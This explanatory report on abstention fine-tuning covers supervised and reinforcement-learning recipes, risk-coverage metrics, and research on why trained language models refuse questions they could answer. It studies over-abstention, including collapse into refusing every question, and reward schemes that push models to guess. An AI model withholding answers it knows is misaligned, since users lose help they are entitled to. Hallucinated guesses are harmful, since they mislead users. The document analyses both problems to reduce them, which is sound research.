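# Effects of abstention fine-tuning on answer accuracy and general capabilities

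## What abstention fine-tuning is and what it might cost

Abstention fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to say "I don't know" when it would probably give a wrong answer. It is meant to reduce hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models present as fact. A language model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict a very large body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller sets of examples, or with rewards for good responses, so that it follows instructions and answers questions. Abstention fine-tuning is part of this later stage.

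"Abstention" here means declining to answer a question for lack of knowledge. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the word more broadly for any refusal to answer, whether because the question has no answer, the model lacks confidence, or a reply would violate human values. The narrower definition excludes refusing to explain how to make a poison, since the model may know the method. Developers teach that behaviour with different data for different reasons.

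Developers can also get abstentions without training. In selective answering, they leave the model unchanged, attach a confidence score to each answer and withhold answers that score below a threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two approaches by where the decision to abstain happens. In selective answering it happens outside the model, after the answer is written, while a trained model decides as it writes. Developers can change an outside threshold at any time, whereas training builds a single answer rate into the model.

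Some loss of helpfulness is hard to avoid, since a model that abstains more will sometimes abstain on a question it could have answered. Fine-tuning also changes parameters that the model uses for other tasks, such as arithmetic and following instructions, so training it to abstain on trivia questions could make it worse at those tasks too.

### Why models guess

A model trained for accuracy learns to guess because a guess can earn a point and an abstention cannot. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than a blank. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew.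 In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this scoring it does better on average than "I don't know". Such scoring is common in the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for an abstention, and the tenth gives partial credit at most.

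### The supervised recipe

One family of methods changes the answers that the model learns to imitate. The details vary by paper, but the procedure is roughly as follows.

1. Researchers take a set of questions with reference answers, such as the trivia collection TriviaQA, and put each question to the model, often several times with some randomness so that the answers can vary.
2. They compare the answers with the reference and work out what share are right. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, call this share the expected accuracy.
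3. They choose a threshold. Questions at or above it count as known, and questions below it count as unknown.
4. Each known question keeps a correct answer as its target. For each unknown question they replace the target with a stock phrase such as "I don't know".
5. They fine-tune the model on these pairs, which makes each target text more probable as a reply to its question.

If the model gives a wrong date in all ten attempts at the birthday question, its expected accuracy is 0 and the question counts as unknown. "I don't know" then replaces the true date in the training set, so the model learns to give that response without learning the date.

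Suppose instead that three of the ten dates are right. Whether the question keeps its answer now depends on the threshold, which varies widely between studies. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) uses a default threshold of 1.0, so anything short of full confidence leads to a refusal. For a supervised baseline in *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 responses per question and substituted "I don't know" only when none was correct. The birthday question would become an abstention example under the first rule but not the second.

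*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the recipe that asks the model each question once. The main form of the method then keeps the reference answer for every question and appends "I am sure" if the model got it right or "I am unsure" if it didn't. A model trained this way still answers every question, but also states its confidence. The paper treats replacing the answer outright as a variant, though later papers often use the name "R-Tuning" for that variant, as Wei and colleagues do for their baseline.

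All these versions treat a correct answer as a sign that the model knows the fact. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, which they use because nobody can look up what a model knows. It can count a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question as knowledge, or treat a fact as unknown when the model could recall it under a different wording.

### Reinforcement learning with a ternary reward

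In the other family of methods, the model produces its own responses instead of learning from written target answers. A grader scores the responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Wei and colleagues use a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compare this with ordinary accuracy training that uses a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including abstentions.

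To turn rewards into changes in the model they use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics. For each question the current model writes a group of responses. GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group by computing an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of the response − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

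The update then raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one. To keep the model from changing too fast, training limits the size of each step and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated model generates new responses, and the cycle repeats.

In a group of four responses to the birthday question, three might give wrong dates and one might say "I don't know". The ternary rewards are then −1, −1, −1 and 0, which average −0.75. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives an advantage of roughly +1.7 for the abstention and −0.6 for each wrong date. The model therefore becomes more likely to abstain on this question and less likely to repeat those dates. Under the binary reward, all four responses would score −1, so every advantage would be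 zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

If two of the four responses give the right date, one gives a wrong date and one abstains, the average reward is +0.25. The abstention scores below that, so the update now pushes the model away from abstaining. In general, the ternary reward favours abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and penalises it when the reverse is true. Wei and colleagues say that abstention is penalised in any group that also contains a correct response, but this is broader than their formula implies. In a group with one right date, two wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention still scores above the average.

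The same tipping point follows from the expected reward. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which exceeds the zero for abstaining only when *p* is above one half. A developer who wants a more cautious model can raise the penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues give the general rule that a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points makes answering worthwhile only above confidence *t*. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 90%.

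Two features of this set-up matter for its possible side effects. GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes, so it has no abstentions to reward if the model never abstains in its samples. A prompt that permits "I don't know" is one way to get some. And because correct answers earn +1, the same training run that teaches the model to abstain also gives it practice in answering. A supervised run does some of this too, through the known questions, but its "I don't know" labels reflect the model before training and stay fixed while the model changes.

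Some methods don't fit either family. Some researchers train on pairs of responses, one better and one worse. Wei and colleagues also tried a hybrid that first finds the questions the model never gets right and then awards +1 for abstaining on them.

### Measures of answering and abstaining

The table below gives invented counts for 100 questions. The rows sort the questions by how the original model did, and the columns by what the model does after abstention fine-tuning.

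| Original model | Correct after training | Wrong after training | Abstains after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong | 5 | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 13 | 37 | 100 |

Coverage, or the answer rate, is the share of questions that the model answers. Here it answers 63 of 100, so coverage is 63%.

Attempted-answer accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers given, which here is 50 out of 63, or about 79%. Risk is one minus this accuracy, or about 21%.

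Overall accuracy divides the correct answers by all questions, which gives 50%. An abstention counts as not correct.

Over-abstention means abstaining on a question that the model would have answered correctly. The table has 12 such cases, or 20% of the 60 questions that the original model got right. Yang and colleagues calculate the rate this way and call it the over-conservativeness score. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls the same behaviour over-refusal. The survey by Wen and colleagues bases the corresponding rate on human labels for which questions deserve an abstention, so it can count a question that the original model did not answer correctly.

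Before training, the model in the example answered every question and scored 60% on both measures of accuracy. After training, its attempted-answer accuracy was 19 points higher and its overall accuracy was 10 points lower. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how each score counts abstentions. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate (wrong answers divided by all questions, 13% in the table) counts it as a right one. Subtracting the hallucination rate from overall accuracy, the default score in Wei and colleagues' work, places an abstention halfway between the two. Attempted-answer accuracy excludes abstentions, so it doesn't reflect how many questions went unanswered. A paper that reports only one of these scores can make the same training look like a success or a failure.

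### Where a cost could fall

Among the questions that the model in the table still answers, training turned five wrong answers into right ones and three right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of two. Nearly all of the rise in accuracy on attempted questions, from 60% to 79%, came from withholding answers, so a higher score on these questions doesn't necessarily mean that the model answers better. Zhang, Diao and colleagues checked for this by giving the original model only the questions that the fine-tuned model chose to answer. If the original does just as well on them, training has taught the model to select easier questions but has not improved its answers.

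Theory can establish which behaviour a reward or metric favours, but not how closely a real model will follow it. Testing a model before and after training measures the total effect of the training recipe, but the summary scores usually mix better answering with more withholding. A stricter test compares the two models at equal answer rates. The untrained model withholds its least confident answers until it answers the same share of questions as the trained one. Any remaining gap in accuracy must come from the answers themselves or from a better choice of which ones to withhold.

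The 12 over-abstentions could reflect suppression, where the model still holds the answer but no longer gives it under ordinary prompting, or forgetting, where it cannot produce the answer under any prompt. The user sees "I don't know" in both cases, but a developer might be able to recover a suppressed answer with another prompt, while a forgotten one would need new training. Item-level studies follow individual questions through training and can identify which correct answers disappeared. Internal studies examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply, and can find traces of an answer that the model does not state, although a trace is weaker evidence than a recovered answer.

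Yang and colleagues do not count answers that go from right to wrong, such as these three, as excess caution, because any kind of fine-tuning can damage what a model could do before. They check for damage with an accuracy measure that accepts a correct answer even when the model adds that it cannot answer.

Abstention fine-tuning can also harm other abilities in two ways. A model trained to abstain on trivia may also abstain on a solvable arithmetic problem, which is an off-target refusal, or it may attempt the problem and do worse than before. General benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following and knowledge can reveal a drop, but if a benchmark marks abstentions as errors, researchers must also count refusals to distinguish lost skill from increased abstention. Comparing training recipes on the same starting model and questions can show whether a loss comes with abstention training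 in general or with a particular recipe. Tests of released models show how the systems people use balance answering against abstaining, but they are weaker evidence about causes because developers change many things between releases.

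## How accuracy on answered questions can rise without better answers

A model can become more accurate on the questions it answers just by withholding more of its wrong answers. Researchers have studied this effect since the 1950s under names such as "reject option" and "selective prediction". Their theory defines what a system gains and loses by abstaining, and a recent extension separates accuracy gains due to withholding answers from those due to better answers.

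### Risk and coverage

C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 set out the earliest theory of abstention, for pattern-recognition systems, which assign each input to one of several classes. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting an input and how the error rate relates to the reject rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in modern notation. In its simplest form, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer has none and an abstention has a penalty of ε. The expected penalty is lowest when the system abstains on every input whose probability of error exceeds ε. If ε is 0.2, the system should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

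The ternary reward, with its 50% threshold, is the case of Chow's rule in which ε is one half.

Chow assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities, in which case the error rate can be calculated from the reject rate alone. When the threshold ε drops slightly, each newly rejected input has an error probability of about ε, so multiplying the number of these inputs by ε gives approximately the number of errors removed. A language model's confidence is only an estimate, so researchers have to count errors on questions with known answers.

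The penalty for abstaining can also be hard to set. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how bad a handover is relative to a mistake. The alternative is to report errors and abstentions separately. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named the relation between them the risk-coverage trade-off. The paper describes a system as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one that decides whether to release it. In the formulas below, *c* is coverage and *r*(*c*) is the risk at that coverage.

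For a system with an adjustable threshold, the risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. Suppose five answers, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Releasing only the top one or two gives a risk of 0, releasing three gives 1/3, four gives 1/4 and all five gives 2/5. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of these values, here about 0.20, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected risk when coverage is chosen at random, with every level equally likely.

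Geifman and El-Yaniv raised an image classifier's accuracy on the images it answered by filtering its answers, without changing the classifier. They had trained it to be right on 93.5% of validation images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They used the highest probability it gave to any class as a confidence score, and the system answered only when that score reached a threshold. They chose the threshold using about 5,000 labelled images, so that the error rate on answered images would stay below a target with high probability, and tested it on about 5,000 others. With a target of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong, so its accuracy on answered images was about 99.1%.

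The result depends on the confidence score. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a larger image collection, at 60% coverage. The error was 10% when the score was the highest class probability, but more than 20% when it was based on how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

Pushing the risk towards zero can remove most of the coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied an idealised setting in which some classifier in the available family makes no errors. Even there, they constructed a case for linear classifiers in which any learner that guarantees zero risk has to reject every input.

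Franc and colleagues proved that an optimal system with the option to abstain can use the same answers as the best system that never abstains and withhold the riskiest. This holds whether the designer sets a penalty for abstention, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage. The proof assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities and can choose any classifier. Real networks are more limited, and Geifman and El-Yaniv thought it reasonable to assume that the best performance requires training the answering and abstaining functions together. A network with limited capacity might, for example, answer some questions better by answering others worse. Risk is calculated only from the answers given, so it would not include the worse answers if they were withheld.

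### Dividing a rise into filtering and better answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues derived a formula that breaks down an abstaining model's risk by what happened to each of the original model's answers. The example below applies it to invented counts for 1,000 questions, 600 of which the original model answered correctly.

| Original model | Correct after training | Wrong after training | Abstains after training | Total |
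|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 525 | 15 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong | 50 | 110 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 575 | 125 | 300 | 1,000 |

The number of errors can fall because the model corrects wrong answers or because it withholds them. It rises when the model breaks answers that used to be right. So:

errors after = errors before − (corrected − broken) − wrong answers withheld

In the example this is 400 − (50 − 15) − 240 = 125. Dividing every term by the number of questions answered after training turns the counts into the risk:

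*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *A* − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *D*

Here *r*₀ is the original model's risk when it answers every question, and *c* is the coverage after training. *A* is answering ability, the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered. *D* is distinguishing ability, the share of abstentions on questions the original model got wrong.

In the example, *r*₀ is 40% and *c* is 70%. Answering ability is 35/700, or 5%, and distinguishing ability is 240/300, or 80%. The formula gives a risk of 400/700 − 35/700 − 240/700 = 125/700, or 17.9%. The first term, 400/700, is the risk the model would have if it changed no answers and abstained only on questions it would have answered correctly, 300 in all.

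The last term, 240/700, overstates what the model gained by choosing its abstentions well, because random abstention removes wrong answers too. If the original model withheld 300 answers by lot, about 120 of them would be wrong and 180 right. It would then give 420 right answers out of 700, and its attempted-answer accuracy would still be 60%. Random abstention has a distinguishing ability equal to *r*₀, here 40%, so only the excess over *r*₀ raises accuracy. Rearranging the formula makes this visible:

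rise in attempted-answer accuracy = *A* + ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × (*D* − *r*₀)

The second part is 3/7 of 40 points, or 17.1 points. Attempted-answer accuracy rises from 60% to 82.1%. Filtering accounts for 17.1 points of that 22.1-point rise, and better answers account for the other 5.0. Overall accuracy falls from 60% to 57.5% because the model withholds 60 right answers and changes 15 others from right to wrong, but corrects only 50 wrong ones.

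A value of *D* is hard to interpret without the coverage. At 70% coverage, a distinguishing ability of 80% leaves 60 over-abstentions. At 50% coverage, 80% would be the highest possible value, because the model would abstain on 500 questions and the original model answered only 400 wrongly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore compare the two abilities only between methods that start from the same model and answer the same share of questions.

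The formula is arithmetically exact, but it classifies each abstention by whether the original model's answer was right. Training may have taught the model the right answer to some of the 240 questions that the original got wrong. If the model still abstains on them, the formula counts those abstentions as well placed. Training may also have made the model lose some of the 60 right answers that it now withholds, and this loss doesn't lower *A*. Answering ability therefore reflects only performance on the questions that the trained model answered.

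### What a single score assumes about abstention

The next table shows the usual scores for the same example and adds two comparison systems. "Random abstention" withholds 300 of the original answers at random. "Filtering only" abstains on the same 300 questions as the trained model but keeps the original answers to the rest.

| | Original model | Random abstention | Filtering only | Trained model |
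|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 420 | 540 | 575 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 280 | 160 | 125 |
| Attempted-answer accuracy | 60% | 60% | 77.1% | 82.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 42% | 54% | 57.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 40% | 28% | 16% | 12.5% |
| Overall accuracy minus hallucination rate | 20 points | 14 points | 38 points | 45 points |

Random abstention cuts the hallucination rate by 12 points, so a lower rate is not evidence that a model has learned when to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give a second example, in which one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model has the lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%), but the second has the higher overall accuracy (72% against 4.95%). Neither measure is enough to tell which model abstains better, because the second might also reach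 99% if it answered only the questions it was most confident about.

In Chow's terms, overall accuracy corresponds to an abstention penalty ε of 1, so the best policy is never to abstain. The hallucination rate corresponds to ε = 0, so a model can score perfectly by abstaining on every question.

Withholding an answer raises attempted-answer accuracy whenever the answer's chance of being right is below the current average. The trained model, at 82.1%, would improve its score by withholding an answer with an 80% chance of being right. As the model withholds more of these answers, the average rises, and the remaining answers need a higher chance of being right to avoid lowering it. A model that maximized this average would answer only the question it was most sure of.

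*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score with an explicit price. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ and an abstention earns nothing, where τ is the confidence above which answering pays. The average score per question is:

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − τ)

In the example, the original model scores 0.6 − τ and the trained model scores 0.575 − 0.7τ, so the trained model scores higher once τ exceeds 1/12. This is because training removed 275 wrong answers and lost 25 right ones, a ratio of 11 to 1. The trained model is worse only for a user who would accept more than 11 extra wrong answers to get one more right answer.

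Stating the penalty for wrong answers makes the trade-off explicit, but a higher score can still come from filtering rather than better answers. Once τ exceeds 60%, even random abstention scores higher than the original model, because answering then loses points on average.

AURC doesn't require choosing a single penalty or coverage level, but it weights errors unevenly. An error in the most confident answer counts at every level of coverage, while an error in the least confident answer counts only at full coverage. With five answers, an error ranked first by confidence adds about 0.46 to the area and one ranked last adds 0.04. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that risk shouldn't be averaged over thresholds in this way. AURC also mixes the accuracy of the answers with the quality of the confidence ranking. Excess-AURC is meant to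 isolate the ranking by subtracting the area that a perfect ranking would have, but the same paper finds that it doesn't fully do so.

Another common measure, AUROC, depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Two models can have the same AUROC even if one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, and their risks at a given coverage will then usually differ greatly. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns that AUROC can mislead for this reason when the models differ, as they do before and after abstention fine-tuning.

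### Comparisons that separate the two effects

Researchers can isolate better answers by testing both models on the same questions. In the example, of the 700 questions that the trained model answers, the original model gets 540 right, or 77.1%, and the trained model gets 82.1% right. The gap of 5.0 points equals answering ability, since both are the net number of corrected answers divided by 700. The check in the *R-Tuning* paper works this way, so it measures the same thing as *A*.

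This comparison doesn't measure how well the model chose when to abstain, because a model that abstained at random could show the same 5-point gain. Small gaps may also be noise, since an unchanged model can give slightly different answers when rerun. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, such reruns produced apparent gains of up to 0.3 points.

Researchers can evaluate abstentions by asking the model for the answers it withheld. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on getting models to abstain according to their confidence, first lets the model answer or abstain, then requires its best guess after each abstention. It treats the abstention as a prediction that the guess will be wrong. If the guesses in the example matched the original answers, and the trained model left its other answers unchanged, it would have withheld 240 of 400 wrong answers (60%) and given 540 of 600 right ones (90%). Unlike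 the formula above, this method evaluates an abstention by what the model would answer now. However, a model trained to say "I don't know" may not give its best answer when forced, so a wrong guess is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

Matched coverage tests answering and abstaining together. In the example, the original model must withhold its 300 least confident answers. If 210 of those are wrong, 190 errors remain and the model's risk is 27.1%. The trained model's risk is 17.9%, which is 9.3 points lower, with 5.0 points coming from better answers and 4.3 from better-chosen abstentions. If a stronger confidence score is used and 260 of the withheld answers are wrong, the original model's risk drops to 20.0% and the gap shrinks to 2.1 points, even though the trained model is unchanged. A weak confidence score can thus make abstention training look good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues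 found that the trained model's average advantage in choosing abstentions disappeared against their strongest score.

The set-up can also affect the gap. In their experiments, the prompt for the reinforcement-trained models allowed "I don't know", while the prompt for the original models asked only for an answer, so part of any difference in answers could come from the prompt. They also left out questions on which any method failed to produce a gradable answer. Most of these failures came from the original models, and counting them as errors would have made those models look worse. The comparison therefore leaves out any benefit from training models to produce gradable answers more often.

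A comparison at matched coverage applies only to that level of coverage, and the ranking of the two systems could reverse at another. Researchers can extend the comparison to lower coverage by adding a confidence filter to the trained model. The filter cannot raise coverage, because the model wrote no answers to the questions on which it abstained.

Neither comparison can establish that learning to abstain improved the answers, because a ternary reward also trains the model to answer, and that training alone might have produced the same gain. To test this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a model trained only for accuracy on the same questions and then combined with a confidence threshold. They report that Feng and colleagues (2023) had already observed in ordinary classification that the gains of systems trained to reject inputs can come from a stronger classifier rather than better rejection.

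## Why training can make a model refuse questions it knows

An ideal learner would abstain only when its chance of being right fell below the threshold set by its training. Real models also abstain on questions they usually get right. In supervised training, the proposed causes are "I don't know" labels that contradict other training examples or go out of date as the model learns. In reinforcement learning, the proposed explanation is that what the model learns from updates on hard questions carries over to easy ones.

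### Conflicting labels in supervised training

In 2024 Zhu and colleagues proposed two causes of over-abstention and a method, CRaFT, to remove them. They call the first cause static conflict. The supervised recipe labels each question by how well the original model answered it, so two questions that the model represents in nearly the same way can get opposite labels. For example, a model might know the capital of one small country but not that of its neighbour. Training then teaches it to answer one question and abstain on the other, and it can end up abstaining on both.

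To look for such pairs, they recorded the network's last-layer activations for each question. They counted an "I don't know" example as conflicting if its activations had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those of at least one known question (1 means the two point in the same direction). Conflicts were common across several combinations of model and dataset. They became rarer when the researchers also selected examples by certainty, keeping the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown questions with the least consistent ones. For open questions, they measured certainty by how similar ten sampled answers were to one another, whether right or wrong.

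The paper's theoretical argument for using certainty is weak. It relies on the premise that the probability of the right answer can jump after a tiny change in the activations, while certainty changes smoothly. But in the paper's own formula, that probability is also a smooth function of the activations. Only the label jumps, when the probability crosses the threshold.

The second cause, dynamic conflict, arises because the labels describe the model before training. Fine-tuning can make a model better at recalling facts, so it may become able to answer a question still labeled "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues tested for this with what they call rehearsal training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly, then measured how its performance on the other questions changed.

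On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, correctness is the probability that the model gives to the right option. It started below 0.5 on 5,175 questions, and after rehearsal on 1,000 examples it rose on 69% of them. On TriviaQA the share was only 12% with up to 3,000 rehearsal examples and 23% with 8,000. These figures count any increase, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 on an MMLU question counts even though the model would still choose a wrong option.

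CRaFT drops the unknown questions on which the model improved during rehearsal, selects from the remaining examples by certainty, and fine-tunes the original model on the selected examples. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers for Llama 3 8B. Almost all other responses are abstentions.

| Training | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
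| None | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on answers | 69.5 | 30.5 | 55.0 | 38.1 |
| Abstention labels from correctness | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| The same, selected by certainty | 57.5 | 15.3 | 49.1 | 18.0 |
| The same, filtered by rehearsal | 62.1 | 18.4 | 43.0 | 11.2 |
| CRaFT (both) | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 |

CRaFT did not bring back the lost right answers, and it gave fewer right answers than the plain recipe in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four test sets. It does better on Zhu and colleagues' own score, which multiplies the wrong answers by the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers and subtracts the result from the right answers. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, removing one wrong answer therefore counts as much as adding about two right ones. CRaFT removed 12.0 points of wrong answers and lost 10.6 points of right ones, so its score rose.

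Separate tests of the two fixes give mixed support for static conflict and little for dynamic conflict. Selecting by certainty alone raised the share of right answers by 4 to 5 points on both open-ended test sets for both models, but it also led to more wrong answers. On the multiple-choice sets, it lowered the share of right answers. Labels do go out of date during training, but filtering out the affected examples by rehearsal alone lowered the share of right answers in all eight comparisons.

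Two other features of the experiment could explain part of the loss. Every abstention-trained model was trained on four "I don't know" targets for every target that gave an answer, a mix that may favour abstention. Fine-tuning without abstention targets also cut correct answers on TriviaQA from 66.8% to 55.0%, so more than half of the drop under the plain recipe could be a general effect of fine-tuning on this dataset.

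### The break-even point and two reward sweeps

In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the intended threshold through the rewards. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns *a*. An answer with probability *p* of being right still earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering pays when:

2*p* − 1 > *a*, or *p* > (*a* + 1)/2

The threshold is 25% for *a* = −0.5, 50% for *a* = 0 and 75% for *a* = 0.5. Raising *a* should make the model abstain on more questions, and the size of the increase depends on how many questions lie between the old and new thresholds.

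Two experiments that varied *a* gave conflicting results on whether this works. In their TruthRL paper, Wei and colleagues found that abstention rose from 15.4% to 33.7% as they increased the reward for it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that coverage fell abruptly between *a* = −1 and *a* = −0.9 and showed little orderly change at higher values.

If the runs used GRPO in its standard form, the way it scales rewards may explain the abrupt fall. In the earlier birthday example, a group contained three wrong dates and one abstention, and with *a* = 0 the abstention had an advantage of +1.7. With *a* = −0.9, the abstention's reward is only 0.1 points higher than a wrong date's, instead of 1 point, but the standard deviation of the rewards is also ten times smaller, so the advantage is still +1.7. At exactly *a* = −1, all four rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Raising *a* even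 slightly above −1 therefore gives abstentions their full advantage in every group that contains both abstentions and wrong answers but no correct ones, and raising it further does not increase that advantage.

An ideal learner could show a jump too. At *a* = −0.9 the threshold is 5%, and a hard set of questions may include many on which the model has almost no chance. If few questions are just above 5%, raising *a* further would change little. Telling this apart from over-abstention requires knowing how many of the withheld answers were right, which coverage doesn't measure.

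The value of *a* does affect groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If a group has two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the three answers have an average reward of 1/3, so the update favours abstention only when *a* is above 1/3. A training set with many moderately difficult questions produces many such groups, so coverage should change gradually with *a*. If the two sweeps used training questions of different difficulty, that could therefore explain why their results disagree, although this is an inference from the arithmetic.

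*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a second effect of the scaling, which appears once abstention is common. In a group of eight responses with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer has an advantage of +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, for any *a* between −1 and 1. On average, the update therefore encourages answering only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. A developer who sets *a* = −0.5 intends a threshold of 25%, but training now discourages answers with a 25% to 50% chance of being right. With *a* = 0.5, training instead encourages some answers that the developer wanted withheld. Che and colleagues proved the result for groups with at most one answer and confirmed it by enumerating the possible group outcomes.

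### The abstention trap

Groups without a right answer push the model towards abstention most strongly early in training, according to Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *KARL*, a paper on a reward that adapts to what the model can currently answer. They sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two question sets. The model learns about abstaining only from groups that contain both abstentions and answers. In most of these groups all the answers were wrong, and in every such group the update favours abstention.

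As the model abstains more, it samples fewer of the right answers that would push it back towards answering. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". When they trained Llama with the ternary reward on the factual questions in Natural Questions, the share of right answers fell sharply in the early steps. With 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on every question. The rewards within each group were then equal, so training stopped changing the model. Larger batches made the drop less severe. The direction of the push follows from the formula, but the collapse was observed in particular runs.

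KARL changes both the reward and the order of training. For each question, the new reward depends on whether any of the eight responses is right:

- If at least one is right, a right answer earns +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1.
- If none is right, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

In the first half of training, KARL uses the new reward on half of the questions and a plain accuracy reward on the other half. The accuracy reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Responses in a group without a right answer therefore all score 0, so the group has no effect on training and cannot push the model towards abstention. In the second half, KARL uses the new reward on every question.

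The table shows percentages of responses on Natural Questions. The original models had a prompt that allowed them to abstain.

| | Llama right | Llama abstains | Llama wrong | Qwen right | Qwen abstains | Qwen wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Accuracy reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
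| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

Both models gave more right answers when trained with KARL than with the ternary reward, and more than they did before training. Compared with the ternary reward, KARL raised Llama's right answers by 7.8 points and its wrong answers by 5.2. It raised Qwen's right answers by 14.4 points and its wrong answers by 19.1, so Qwen scores lower with KARL under the +1, 0, −1 scoring. KARL avoided excessive refusals partly by letting the models guess more.

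The reward's design makes this likely. If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt, at least one of eight attempts will be right 57% of the time, and KARL would then punish abstention on a question the model gets wrong 90% of the time. With four attempts per question instead of eight, the reward treated more questions as unknown, and Llama's right answers fell from 42.7% to 32.2%.

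Most of the recovered accuracy came from the order of training. When Gao and colleagues used the new reward on every question from the start, Llama answered 36.0% of questions correctly, close to the 34.9% under the ternary reward. When they skipped the final stage, it answered 50.6% correctly and 31.4% incorrectly. When the first stage used only the accuracy reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage then had no abstentions to reinforce, and the final model still answered every question.

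These results fit the idea that early abstentions prevent the model from learning to answer, but they don't show how many of the abstentions were mistakes. The accuracy-trained Llama got 56.3% of the questions right, 13.6 points more than KARL's, but it answered every question, so some of that difference comes from correct guesses that a cautious model should withhold.

### How hard questions can silence easy ones

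A model can also abstain on questions that it almost always gets right. The trap alone does not explain this, since the groups for those questions favour answering. Che and colleagues attribute it to what the questions share inside the network. In their simplified model, a "gate" first computes a score *v* for each question, which sets the probability of answering at *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). Part of *v* is the same for all questions and acts as a general tendency to answer. If the training set is hard, most updates lower this shared part, so the model answers fewer easy questions as well as fewer hard ones.

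Developers usually rely on the penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent such extreme changes. Che and colleagues proved that it fails here. If *m* is the average reward for answering a question, *v*₀ the original model's score and β the strength of the penalty, then the update to *v* is proportional to:

*P*(1 − *P*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

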